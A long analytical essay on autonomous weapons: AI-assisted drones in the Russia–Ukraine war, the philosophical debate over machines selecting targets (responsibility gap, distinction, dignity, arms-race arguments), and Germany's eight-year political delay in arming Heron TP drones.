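In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Tan writes in Just Security that operators selected the final targets by hand. The drones carried software that could identify and rank targets and correct the flight path after the signal was lost, so they were semi-autonomous weapons with some of the equipment of autonomous ones. The strikes are well established, but outsiders can't tell how often the link failed and the software had to complete the attack. Targets at an airfield are unusually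 easy for such software to identify, because parked military aircraft are large, stationary and hard to confuse with anything civilian.

Manufacturers' claims about terminal guidance call for some caution. The Russian company ZALA Aero has reported that its Lancet loitering munition hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the footage looked more like a person steering the munition until impact.

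### How common autonomous attack is in 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, said that drones account for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This is the most quoted figure in the war in Ukraine, but it counts all drones, and people fly most of them.

There are no reliable figures for hit rates or for the share of attacks in which software chose the target. The closest available figure is an estimate by the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, reported by Calibre Defence, that the V2U flew 30 to 50 sorties a day in mid-May 2025. For comparison, CSIS gives about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, or roughly 73 a day. The estimate suggests that the V2U was in regular use, but it covers sorties, not hits, and dates from a period when the drone still had a modem.

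Only descriptions are available for 2026. Meduza wrote in August that both sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach to a target an operator had chosen. In September, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) said that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived, but that hundreds or thousands of such drones were plausible within a few years. The same month, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

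Russia has since gone further, at least in navigation. On 2 December it struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but the drones used that day did not necessarily all choose their own targets.

Ukraine's position on human approval is known mainly from officials' remarks, especially Fedorov's. Years ago, as digital minister, he called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step", according to One News Page's *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*. In 2026, as defence minister, he told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots* that only autonomous weapons could ensure the world's security. His aides said the technology was mostly for identifying equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry was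 also giving companies access to more than five million annotated battlefield videos for training AI, and some of the videos show how people run or hide as a drone closes in.

By the end of July President Zelensky had dismissed Fedorov. Fedorov then said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea that chose its own targets with no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Given this test, Ukraine evidently had no absolute rule that a human must approve every attack, whatever its normal practice.

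### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs one radio signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack. Terminal guidance is the simplest solution because software has to take over only for those seconds.

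Satellite navigation is also easy to jam, and without it a drone may never reach the target area. A drone can instead find its way by comparing the ground below with stored photographs. But if the target has moved or nobody knew its exact position, the drone has to search for it or the flight is wasted. The V2U's designers gave the drone software to search with and removed the modem, which left Ukraine with no control signal to jam.

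Each of these changes has a straightforward military reason, so commanders can end up with something close to a killer robot without wanting one. The last change also prevents a supervisor from vetoing an attack, so the V2U skipped the Pentagon's operator-supervised category.

Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so a person keeps full control until impact. According to CSIS, the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, which is why the Molniya's designers preferred software.

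### Errors, costs and friendly fire

The main obstacle is recognizing targets. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify a target, or to retrain the software for new or complex surroundings. More footage will help, and Ukraine has an enormous amount. But the enemy also adapts by covering vehicles or changing their outline, and without a link, an operator can't help a drone identify an object unlike those it was trained on.

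Cost is a smaller obstacle than it once was, though it still matters for the cheapest drones. Meduza puts the price of the Nvidia computer at a few hundred dollars. The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300, so the computer could double the price of a weapon valued mainly for being cheap. It would barely change the price of a Lancet, which costs about $50,000. Ruberry (2026) points out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Russia also has to buy the computer on resale markets, since Nvidia does not sell it there.

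Autonomous drones also risk hitting their own side. Both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks and have captured vehicles from each other, so a drone can correctly identify a T-72 and still destroy a friendly one. This risk may explain where the known tests took place. Russia tried its AI-equipped Molniyas on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city, and Ukraine tried its drone in Crimea, which Russia occupies. Neither attacker had a front line of its own troops there, which made the tests safer for its soldiers but not for civilians.

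### Whether ethics slowed either side

There is little sign that ethical concerns have delayed these weapons. CSIS writes that Russia has continued to refine the V2U despite civilian casualties. In Ukraine, opposition to Fedorov's plans was mostly practical. Generals and assault troops thought talk of robot armies was unrealistic given the conditions of trench fighting, and he also clashed with arms suppliers over contracts. The Red Cross wants people to keep applying the laws of war to each attack, but Kramer found Fedorov's approach popular in Ukraine. In a July 2026 poll, 72 percent of Ukrainians opposed his dismissal. The poll was about the minister rather than autonomous weapons, but it hardly suggests widespread public opposition to them.

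The aides' emphasis on equipment rather than soldiers could reflect a moral limit. It could equally reflect that a tank is easier to identify than a soldier, especially one who is surrendering. Fedorov did not give ethics as the reason Ukraine had not mass-produced its autonomous drone.

Ethics may have had more effect on what the two governments admit. Both claim that their battlefield command software only presents options to a commander, who decides. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that it was impossible to find out how far this was true, and that commanders under time pressure often follow the AI's suggestions (reprinted in Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026).

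### From a cheap drone to a combat jet

A $300 drone that can choose its own target has several advantages that don't carry over to a fighter-sized jet, so the jet may not gain the same ability soon.

Armies can afford to lose small attack drones when their software fails. A drone that attacks a haystack by mistake costs its army a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and the army was going to lose the drone anyway. Russia and Ukraine can therefore test immature software in combat and correct its faults in the next batch. No air force will learn nearly as fast by losing jets that cost tens of millions of dollars each.

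A loitering munition can also make only one attack, with a small warhead, usually within a few dozen kilometres of its launch. A jet carries several larger weapons much farther and could repeat the same mistake until it had used them all. It must then return through its own side's air defences. The jet's task is often harder too, because it may have to tell hostile aircraft from friendly and civilian ones, whereas a loitering munition can recognise a radar by its signal, and little else looks like a column of tanks.

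Jamming also creates different pressure for autonomy in small drones and in jets. Hills, trees and cheap jammers cut the link between a small, low-flying drone and its operator. A jet flies higher, can carry better radios, and may have a crewed aircraft nearby whose pilot can approve an attack. But a jet deep in enemy airspace could lose contact for much longer than a small drone does, and would then need autonomy even more. Software developed for small drones might also be used in larger ones.

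The Harpy has been hunting radars without an operator's approval for more than thirty years. The X-45A was designed about a decade later to destroy the same kind of target, but it needed a pilot's consent to attack.

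## The ethical objections to machines that choose targets, and the replies

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a person's consent to each attack matters in itself or only because it prevents mistakes. Better software could eventually make that consent unnecessary only in the second case.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face it here. His argument, now known as the responsibility gap, runs roughly as follows:

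1. A way of fighting is just only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a machine really chooses its own targets, we cannot fairly hold its programmers, its commander or the machine itself responsible.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to an enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody can be held responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died.

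Sparrow defends the second claim by ruling out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control everything it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander is a more plausible candidate, because we do blame an officer whose shells land off target, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the machine's own choices determine who dies. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and if it could, we would have to mourn it like a soldier, which defeats the purpose of sending it. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control fully and too immature to take the blame.

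The usual reply is that the commander is responsible, because the law already holds commanders responsible for human subordinates, who are also autonomous. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, pointed out that this rule applies only if the commander knew or should have known that the subordinate planned a crime, and then failed to prevent or punish it. A commander may not understand the software well enough to know that it would attack unlawfully.

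Champagne and Tonkens argue in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This largely answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since someone who knowingly volunteers for a risk can hardly call it unfair. But if the machine killed prisoners, having volunteered would not make that person guilty of murder. A court could punish the volunteer for accepting a reckless risk, which is a different and usually less serious wrong.

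A more basic reply is that the second premise describes something incoherent. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes a charge of this kind and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. On one version of the charge, a machine cannot be enough of a decision-maker to relieve its commander of responsibility without bearing some itself. Sparrow's answer, the child soldier, is fairly good, because children do seem able to make decisions that relieve a commander of responsibility without being responsible themselves.

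Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act on beliefs and goals of their own, and no known aircraft does. He writes that "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical questions, and the V2U is much closer to those weapons than to the machines he has in mind. An officer who launches one over a town is responsible in much the same way as an officer who shells the town. Current aircraft still leave a practical gap in responsibility when dozens of people each contributed a little and nobody can reconstruct why the software fired. Heyns suggested that armed forces could assign responsibility before each use and record everything the machine does, which would narrow that gap considerably.

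### Whether software can tell whom to attack

*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Amanda Sharkey, 2018) summarises a more practical objection from Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The laws of war require attackers to tell fighters from civilians (distinction), and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Human Rights Watch argued that machines cannot obey these rules because they lack the human judgement both require, and that states should therefore ban fully autonomous weapons.

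The argument depends on whether the rules of war need human judgement. The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubts that software can understand scenes that a person can, such as insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only through an act that is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that applying such tests requires understanding the whole situation, including people's intentions. Proportionality is harder still to judge. Software might work out which bomb would kill the fewest children near a school, but whether to attack there at all depends on how much the target matters that day.

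The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, replies that machines need only do better than real soldiers, who often behave badly. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

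Arkin expects machines to have several advantages over people. They can hold fire until a target is confirmed, because they don't need to protect themselves. They feel no anger or fear. They can combine information from more sensors than a person can, and do it faster. They can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin cites this tendency as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

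The survey is good evidence about people but not about machines. It also covers ground troops, whose abuses included kicking and hitting civilians, which an aircraft cannot do. And remotely piloted drones already have the first of Arkin's advantages, since nobody is shooting at the operator. An autonomous jet should therefore be compared with a fairly safe remote operator, and the case for the jet is much weaker in that comparison.

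But if Arkin turns out to be right and machines become better than people at sparing civilians, the objection would count against a ban, because a government that had banned them would have to fight with weapons that spare fewer civilians. According to a reply to Human Rights Watch on Lawfare, a website about national security law, a ban could erode distinction and proportionality.

### How Arkin's ethical governor works

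Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed a program to make an armed machine obey the laws of war. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon, and it works in this order:

1. The targeting software identifies a target and proposes an attack. Its certainty about the target must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
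2. The governor converts sensor data, maps and orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It retrieves the rules. The laws of war are in permanent memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. The rules for the current mission are in temporary memory.
4. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
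5. It checks whether the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the attack if none does.
6. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that destroys the target with the least harm to bystanders. If even the best option does too much harm for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.
7. It either lets the weapon go or reports which rule prevented the attack.

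An attack therefore goes ahead only if no prohibition applies, at least one rule requires it, and the expected harm to bystanders, D, does not exceed L(m), the most harm allowed for a target of importance m (on a scale from 1 to 5).

The laboratory tested this in simulation. A drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. The drone then found an enemy convoy with a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi nearby. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

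In this design, a person decided in advance how much civilian harm was acceptable for a target of that importance, without knowing that the taxi would be there. That is enough for Arkin's purposes. Asaro would object that the law requires someone to deliberate about the lives at stake in this attack, and that filling in a table beforehand does not count as doing so.

The simulation also gave the governor correct information about what was on the ground, which Arkin's group openly assumed software would eventually be able to provide. Identifying what is on the ground is the hardest task for drones in Ukraine, so the governor deals with the easier part of the problem. AI has improved greatly since the simulation, and current models can often recognise a funeral in a photograph. There is much less public evidence that they can do so reliably from a moving aircraft while an enemy tries to fool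 them.

### Being killed by a machine

Suppose software could do all of this perfectly. Asaro distinguishes the empirical question of whether a machine could make decisions about life and death acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. His answer to the moral question is roughly this:

1. Even in war, people have a right not to be killed arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that particular case.
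3. No machine can do this considering for us.
4. We therefore have a duty not to leave the decision to kill to a machine.

Asaro argues that the person who presses the button must also have training, information and enough time to think, and must be accountable for the result. He writes that somebody who has to approve a rapid stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton".

Other writers object on grounds of dignity. Heyns argued that a human being must reckon with the loss of each life, and that machines, which "lack morality and mortality", should not have power over life and death. Human Rights Watch has since objected that algorithms "reduce people to data points". Some add that a person targeted by a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

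Critics say the dignity objection is vague. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a post on a Red Cross blog, Pop (2018) complained that campaigners had not explained what they meant by dignity. If it means the ability to make one's own choices, any weapon that kills people violates it. By Amanda Sharkey's account, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher agrees that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in constant dread. But he denies that a machine's decision is degrading in itself, and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways, none of them unique to such weapons.

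Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some circumstances, but argued that, unlike accepted weapons, it fails to show respect for enemy soldiers. A published response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), called this contrast "illusory".

For aircraft, this response is quite convincing. A pilot who fires a missile at a radar contact fifty kilometres away never sees the people on board, and they cannot plead with the pilot. But a pilot might refuse to fire. Arkin cites a study in which half of the F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. Many probably never had a good opportunity, but if even a few were reluctant to kill, an autonomous fighter would lack that restraint. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine also dehumanises the people who order it and wears down their moral inhibitions.

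The dignity argument is strongest for small drones that target individual people and weakest for jets that attack radars, missile launchers or other aircraft. It hardly applies to an attack on a radar site with no one in it.

### Wars without pilots to lose

The fourth objection, which Asaro and Heyns both make, is that governments with such machines will go to war more readily. Fear of losing their own soldiers discourages governments from fighting, and machines reduce those losses. More people may therefore die in total.

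Total war deaths equal the number of wars multiplied by the average deaths in each. Even if machines cut the deaths per war by a third, the total would rise if the number of wars grew by more than half. Nobody knows how much machines would change either number, so the risk of more wars may or may not outweigh the lives saved.

An obvious reply is that the same argument would count against body armour and precise bombs. These also protect soldiers, and few people want to abolish them to keep war frightening. Heyns answers that reducing a risk is different from removing it, and he doubts that "war" is still the right word when one side faces no danger. He also rejects the claim that machines replace ground troops, because if the public would not support sending troops, the alternative to sending machines may be to use no force.

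That fairly describes some drone strikes outside war zones. It fits a war between similar powers poorly, since both sides will have machines and still have people to lose. The war in Ukraine has killed very large numbers of soldiers despite the heavy use of drones.

The objection is to removing the crew, and a remotely piloted aircraft does that too. Autonomy adds less, though it lets a government strike where no radio link reaches and lets fewer people operate more aircraft. It could also start a fight that no government wanted. Asaro compares this danger to the fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, in the Dow Jones share index on 6 May 2010, which automated trading accelerated. Two patrols of autonomous aircraft might escalate in a similar way before anyone could intervene.

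### Sparing pilots and keeping up with the enemy

There is also a moral case for these aircraft. Commanders owe it to the people they command not to risk their lives needlessly, so they should send an unmanned aircraft rather than a pilot if it can do the job equally well. Even Noel Sharkey (2012), an opponent, thought commanders would probably use armed robots whenever these could keep soldiers out of danger.

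This is a good argument for taking the pilot out of the aircraft, but not for letting the aircraft choose its targets. A person can select targets over a link from a safe distance. The argument supports autonomous attack only if the person who approves the shots has to fly nearby, as the pilot of a crewed fighter would. Letting the unmanned aircraft attack on its own might then allow that pilot to stay farther back.

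The argument from rivalry goes further. Sparrow gave the clearest early statement of it, though he disliked its conclusion. He expected that some decisions in air combat would have to be made faster than a person can make them. The radio link is also an obvious target. A side that waited for human approval would therefore lose to one that did not, and once one country stopped requiring approval, the rest would have a strong incentive to follow. Supporters of autonomous weapons can add that a government's duty to protect its citizens forbids it from choosing a method of fighting that guarantees defeat.

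Events have supported the argument about communication links better than the argument about speed. Russia evidently removed the V2U's modem because of jamming. The best examples of the need for speed are defensive guns such as the Phalanx, which have seconds to stop a missile, whereas an air force planning to bomb a radar site usually has hours. The argument from speed therefore supports autonomy in defence and in close air combat, but it only weakly supports autonomy in general.

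O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, contrasts two views of legal and ethical norms. One holds that they must give way when they hinder a country in an arms race, and the other that they cannot be revised for that reason. The second view is consistent, but a government that expects to lose a war by holding it will probably abandon it.

A better answer is that the incentives are real but don't justify abandoning human approval. Each side may gain by abandoning it whatever the other does, yet both may end up worse off than if both had kept it, because their machines could start or widen a war by accident. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The usual solution is an agreement that each side can verify. Verification is unusually difficult here because a software update and an order can be enough to turn a semi-autonomous jet into an autonomous one.

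### An unidentified aircraft and a lost link

The objections and the replies both apply to a case that air forces will have to plan for. An unmanned jet is patrolling during a war, and a pilot in a crewed fighter far behind it approves its shots. The enemy jams the link between them. The jet's radar then detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away that does not respond to identification signals. The two are closing at 500 metres per second, so they will meet in two minutes. The other aircraft may be an enemy fighter, a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, or an airliner off its route.

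If the jet has only itself to protect, it should not fire. Turning away or going closer to look risks an expensive machine but nobody's life. The duty to protect pilots gives no reason to shoot, because the jet has no pilot.

Now suppose the jet is protecting a tanker aircraft with four people on board. Let p be the probability that the unknown aircraft is an enemy that will destroy the tanker unless the jet fires. Suppose that otherwise it is an airliner carrying 200 people. Leaving aside the life of the enemy pilot, firing saves lives on average only if

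4p > 200(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 98 percent. If the innocent possibility is a friendly fighter with one pilot, the same calculation gives only 20 percent. No air force would shoot at something that was probably friendly, and the laws of war do not reduce to counting lives. But the calculation shows that the certainty the software needs depends heavily on what else might be in that part of the sky. A commander can often judge this before take-off.

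If the jet fires and destroys an airliner, responsibility fairly clearly lies with the commander who permitted attacks on unidentified aircraft where airliners fly. The objection about distinction is more serious, since two minutes of radar data may not be enough to identify the aircraft. But people might do no better. The crew of the Vincennes made the decision themselves when they shot down an Iranian airliner. The objection about dignity is that nobody would have made a decision about these particular passengers, but it is hard to believe that the Iranian airliner's passengers were better off because a person made the decision.

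If the link is lost, the commander still controls the jet through the instructions given for that situation. The jet would remain semi-autonomous if it were told to withdraw, or to follow the other aircraft at a distance until the link returns. An instruction to fire only after the other aircraft has fired would permit an autonomous attack, but a narrow one. Heyns thought a machine restricted to returning fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law. Of these options, permission to fire at anything unidentified would protect the passengers least, because it would leave the most decisions to the software.

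### From "this is wrong" to "this will be delayed"

Even a correct ethical objection delays a programme only if it persuades someone who can stop or slow the work, and only if the programme would otherwise have moved faster. After the Pentagon had dropped the X-45A's successor for other reasons, for example, ethical doubts could hardly delay it.

It also matters what would happen to each argument as the technology improved.

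| Argument | Effect of better technology | Does it also apply to remotely piloted aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would be responsible | Weaker if the software becomes more predictable, stronger if it develops goals of its own | Hardly |
| Machines cannot judge whom to attack | Weaker, and perhaps eventually a reason to use them | No |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Little or none | Partly, since the killer is also distant |
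| Wars become easier to start | None, or stronger | Yes, almost entirely |
| Commanders should spare their pilots | Stronger | Yes |
| Whoever waits for approval will lose | Stronger with faster weapons, weaker with links that resist jamming | No, it is a reason to replace them |

Only the objection about judging targets is naturally an argument for delay, because it no longer applies once the software is good enough. The dignity argument, if it is sound, supports a permanent ban. This may be why *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, which surveys the strategic, military and ethical concerns, urges campaigners in its subtitle to put human dignity first. Amanda Sharkey also supports a ban but thinks it wiser to combine several arguments because "dignity" is so unclear. Choosing which argument to emphasize is difficult for campaigners because their most precise one, about judging targets, is also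 the one that engineers might answer with better software.

The ethical objections could delay full autonomy most directly through law. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians should fail that check, but governments carry it out themselves and need not publish the result. A ban based on the dignity argument would probably require a new treaty, which states have discussed at the UN. Dumouchel quotes the scholar Jeangène Vilmer as saying that any ban based on the unproven risk of a weapon that does not yet exist is "doomed to failure". Weapons such as the V2U now exist, but persuading an army to give up a weapon it already uses may be no easier.

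Armed forces can also delay autonomy through their own procurement rules that require more tests or approval from senior officials. Heyns praised the original US directive of 2012 as "a form of moratorium". Such rules can slow a programme without forbidding it, and a minister can waive or rewrite them.

Companies and engineers can refuse to do the work. In 2015 nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but signing a letter is much easier than turning down a contract. The AI company Anthropic went further when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. A refusal delays these weapons only if nobody else can supply the same thing. Russian drones, for example, carry Nvidia computers even though Nvidia does not sell them to Russia.

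Military culture may matter more than any of these arguments. Sir Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in Iraq in 2003, wrote that "we cannot take the human" out of the loop, because somebody has to make a last assessment of proportionality. When Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's largest robotics programme, the manager quickly insisted that people would approve every use of lethal force. Officers have a selfish reason to agree, since they do not want to be blamed for decisions they did not make. So the responsibility gap could delay autonomous weapons even if Sparrow's philosophical argument is mistaken.

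But an army that seems to hold back a weapon on moral grounds may simply distrust the machine. The US Army sent three armed ground robots to Iraq in 2007 and, as far as Noel Sharkey could tell, never used them in action. One official explanation was that the first time soldiers switched on such a robot, its gun moved when it should not have.

The remaining route is through voters, who can elect a parliament that refuses to pay for a weapon or make ministers afraid to ask for it. This works only where many people care about the subject and parliament has real control over what the armed forces buy. Germany meets both conditions, and its politicians argued for years over whether to arm drones that a person would still control.

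## Germany's delay in arming drones, and its ethics rules for future combat aircraft

German politicians argued for eight years over whether to put missiles on a drone that a pilot would fly from the ground. Parliament held a hearing on the question in 2014 and approved the missiles in April 2022. The case is good evidence that an ethical debate can delay a military aircraft, though this one was not autonomous and ethics was only one cause of the delay.

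### From an unarmed lease to 140 missiles

In 2016 the German defence ministry decided to lease the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone that can carry weapons, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*. The March 2018 coalition agreement between the conservative CDU/CSU and the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD), quoted in Frey (2021), provided for the lease but postponed the question of arming the drone. The Bundestag, the German parliament, was to decide that separately, and only after a detailed legal and ethical appraisal.

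The Bundestag's defence and budget committees approved the lease on 13 June 2018. *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), a presentation by Forum DL21, an association on the SPD's left, gives the terms as five drones until about 2029, with an option on two more, for between €897 million and €1.44 billion. The price included €50 million to prepare the drones for weapons, although the lease allowed only unarmed reconnaissance and Germany had not yet held the promised debate on arming them.

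SPD (2021), the final report of a party working group, criticises the ministry for holding its first discussion event only in May 2020 and declaring the debate finished two months later. The SPD then secured a further expert hearing in October. According to DW's *No armed drones for the German army*, by December the ministry had a purchase contract ready and the SPD had indicated that it would agree. Both committees expected to vote on 16 December.

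On the evening before the vote, the SPD refused its support. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said that the line between defending soldiers' lives "and killing with a joystick is extremely thin", and that the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough. Earlier that month, Tobias Lindner of the Greens had said that both sides had made their arguments and the SPD had to choose, DW reported.

The SPD set up its working group in March 2021. On 12 October, about two weeks after the party won the federal election, the group recommended that Germany could consider arming the drones under strict conditions, though two members disagreed. The SPD's new coalition with the Greens and the liberal FDP included armed drones in its programme that winter. On 6 April 2022 the budget committee approved the purchase, which Jennings (2022) puts at about €150 million. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees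 on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022) adds that 60 missiles were for training and 80 for possible combat. A later parliamentary question, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, also dates the decision to spring 2022.

### A person would have approved each attack

The defence ministry set out its case in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020). Licensed military pilots would fly the Heron TP remotely, so the ministry did not count it as an autonomous weapon. If German troops came under attack, the crew would report the drone's sensor findings to a command post in the area, which could watch the same video. An officer there would check the rules of engagement and decide whether to release a weapon. The crew would then carry out the attack, which they could break off at any time. This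 procedure would have kept a human in the loop and was almost the same as the one for Germany's crewed Tornado jets.

The ministry wanted the missiles mainly to protect soldiers. On 31 August 2019 the crew of an unarmed German drone watched Taliban fighters set up a rocket position near the German camp in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The fighters fired eight rockets, four of which hit the camp. Nobody was hurt, because the drone had provided a warning, but its crew could not stop the attack. The ministry argued that an armed drone could have destroyed the launchers at once.

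### How much the fear of autonomy mattered

Some critics told the ministry that armed drones might be a step towards autonomous warfare, and that it was ethically unacceptable for an algorithm to decide on the use of force. The ministry replied that people would always make this decision, and that the government rejected lethal autonomous weapons and wanted them banned internationally. This reply addresses the Heron TP well, but the critics were worried about what would come after it.

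The SPD's working group listed the drift towards fully automated weapons as one of its three main objections to armed drones. The others were that they would take money from more effective protection for soldiers and that they might turn local civilians against a foreign mission. The group unanimously demanded a categorical rejection of fully automated drones. It also wanted the people making decisions to be in the area of operations, where they could judge the danger to soldiers and civilians.

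Peace campaigners linked the Heron TP more directly to later aircraft. The campaign website Neue Entspannungspolitik reported a demand that Germany give up armed drones, renounce the drone swarms of Europe's planned combat aircraft and work for a worldwide ban on unmanned lethal weapons.

But most of the opposition was to remote killing by people. In his remark about the joystick, Walter-Borjans assumed that a person would control the drone. In their motion of 15 December 2020, *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen* (Göring-Eckardt and Hofreiter, 2020), the Greens argued that states had mostly used armed drones for killings that violated international law and destabilised whole regions. Veterans of the American drone programme had made a similar case to about a dozen SPD members of parliament on 3 December, warning that missiles would turn surveillance drones into instruments of constant terror.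 DFG-VK, a German peace society, describes the meeting in its statement *Bis alle gesprochen haben, ist die Drohnendebatte noch nicht beendet!* (2020).

The conditions attached in 2022 fit this interpretation. Parliament must explicitly authorise armed drones for each mission, and the operators must be stationed in the area, according to Overt Defense (2022). The resolution also required the government to draft binding principles for using the drones and submit them to two committees. Stationing operators nearby addresses the fear that people thousands of kilometres away will kill with detachment. It does little to prevent autonomy, since software can choose a target just as easily when its supervisor is nearby.

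### Ethics, elections and Ukraine

Coalition politics contributed to the delay. The SPD, the junior partner in a government facing an election within a year, turned against arming the drones just before the vote on the issue. It accepted arming them only when it was about to lead the next government. In a press release, Thorsten Frei, the CDU/CSU's parliamentary manager, called the SPD's about-turn on defence not credible (Frei, 2022).

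But the moral opposition within the SPD was real, since it continued when opposing the missiles no longer helped the party. At the SPD's conference in December 2021, its youth wing attacked the coalition agreement's passage on armed drones and forced the leadership to discuss it again, according to press reports collected by Rassbach in *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen auf dem Bundesparteitag*.

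Cost explains little of Germany's delay in arming its drones, because the missiles cost far less than the lease. A legal challenge to the choice of the Heron TP also explains little, because it concerned the lease rather than the weapons, and it failed, according to Army Recognition's *Germany to invest EUR 152 mn to arm its MALE Heron TP*.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably eased the final approval vote six weeks later. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) describes Germany as "shaken" by the invasion. But the invasion cannot explain the SPD's change of position, because the working group's recommendation and the coalition agreement both came before it.

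| Stage | Length | Main causes of delay | Part played by ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of the Heron TP in 2016 to the lease in June 2018 | About two years | A legal challenge; disagreement over weapons | Some |
| Lease to the planned vote in December 2020 | Two and a half years | The promised appraisal started late, and so did the aircraft | Some, with little practical effect |
| SPD refusal to approval in April 2022 | Sixteen months | Moral objections within the SPD; the election | Probably most |

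Ethics probably delayed the approval by one to two years. The best-documented part of that delay is the sixteen months after the SPD's refusal. The required ethical appraisal may account for some of the earlier delay, but in late 2020 the first drones were not due to be operational until March 2021. Fear of later autonomy probably explains a few months at most, since the SPD had that fear both before and after it changed its mind, and was satisfied with a condition that addressed it.

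The delay had even less practical effect. The armed forces planned to send the Heron TP to Afghanistan from 2021 and to Mali from 2024, according to a question to the German government in *Kosten und Nutzen der „Drohnendebatte“*. When a soldier asked in a defence ministry web chat how soon armed drones would be ready, the ministry answered that after a vote it would still have to buy and certify the weapons and train the crews. German troops left Afghanistan in the summer of 2021 and Mali in 2023. Even if the SPD had agreed to arm the drones in December 2020, the missiles would almost certainly have come too late for the troops in Kunduz.

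### Ethics rules for the Future Combat Air System

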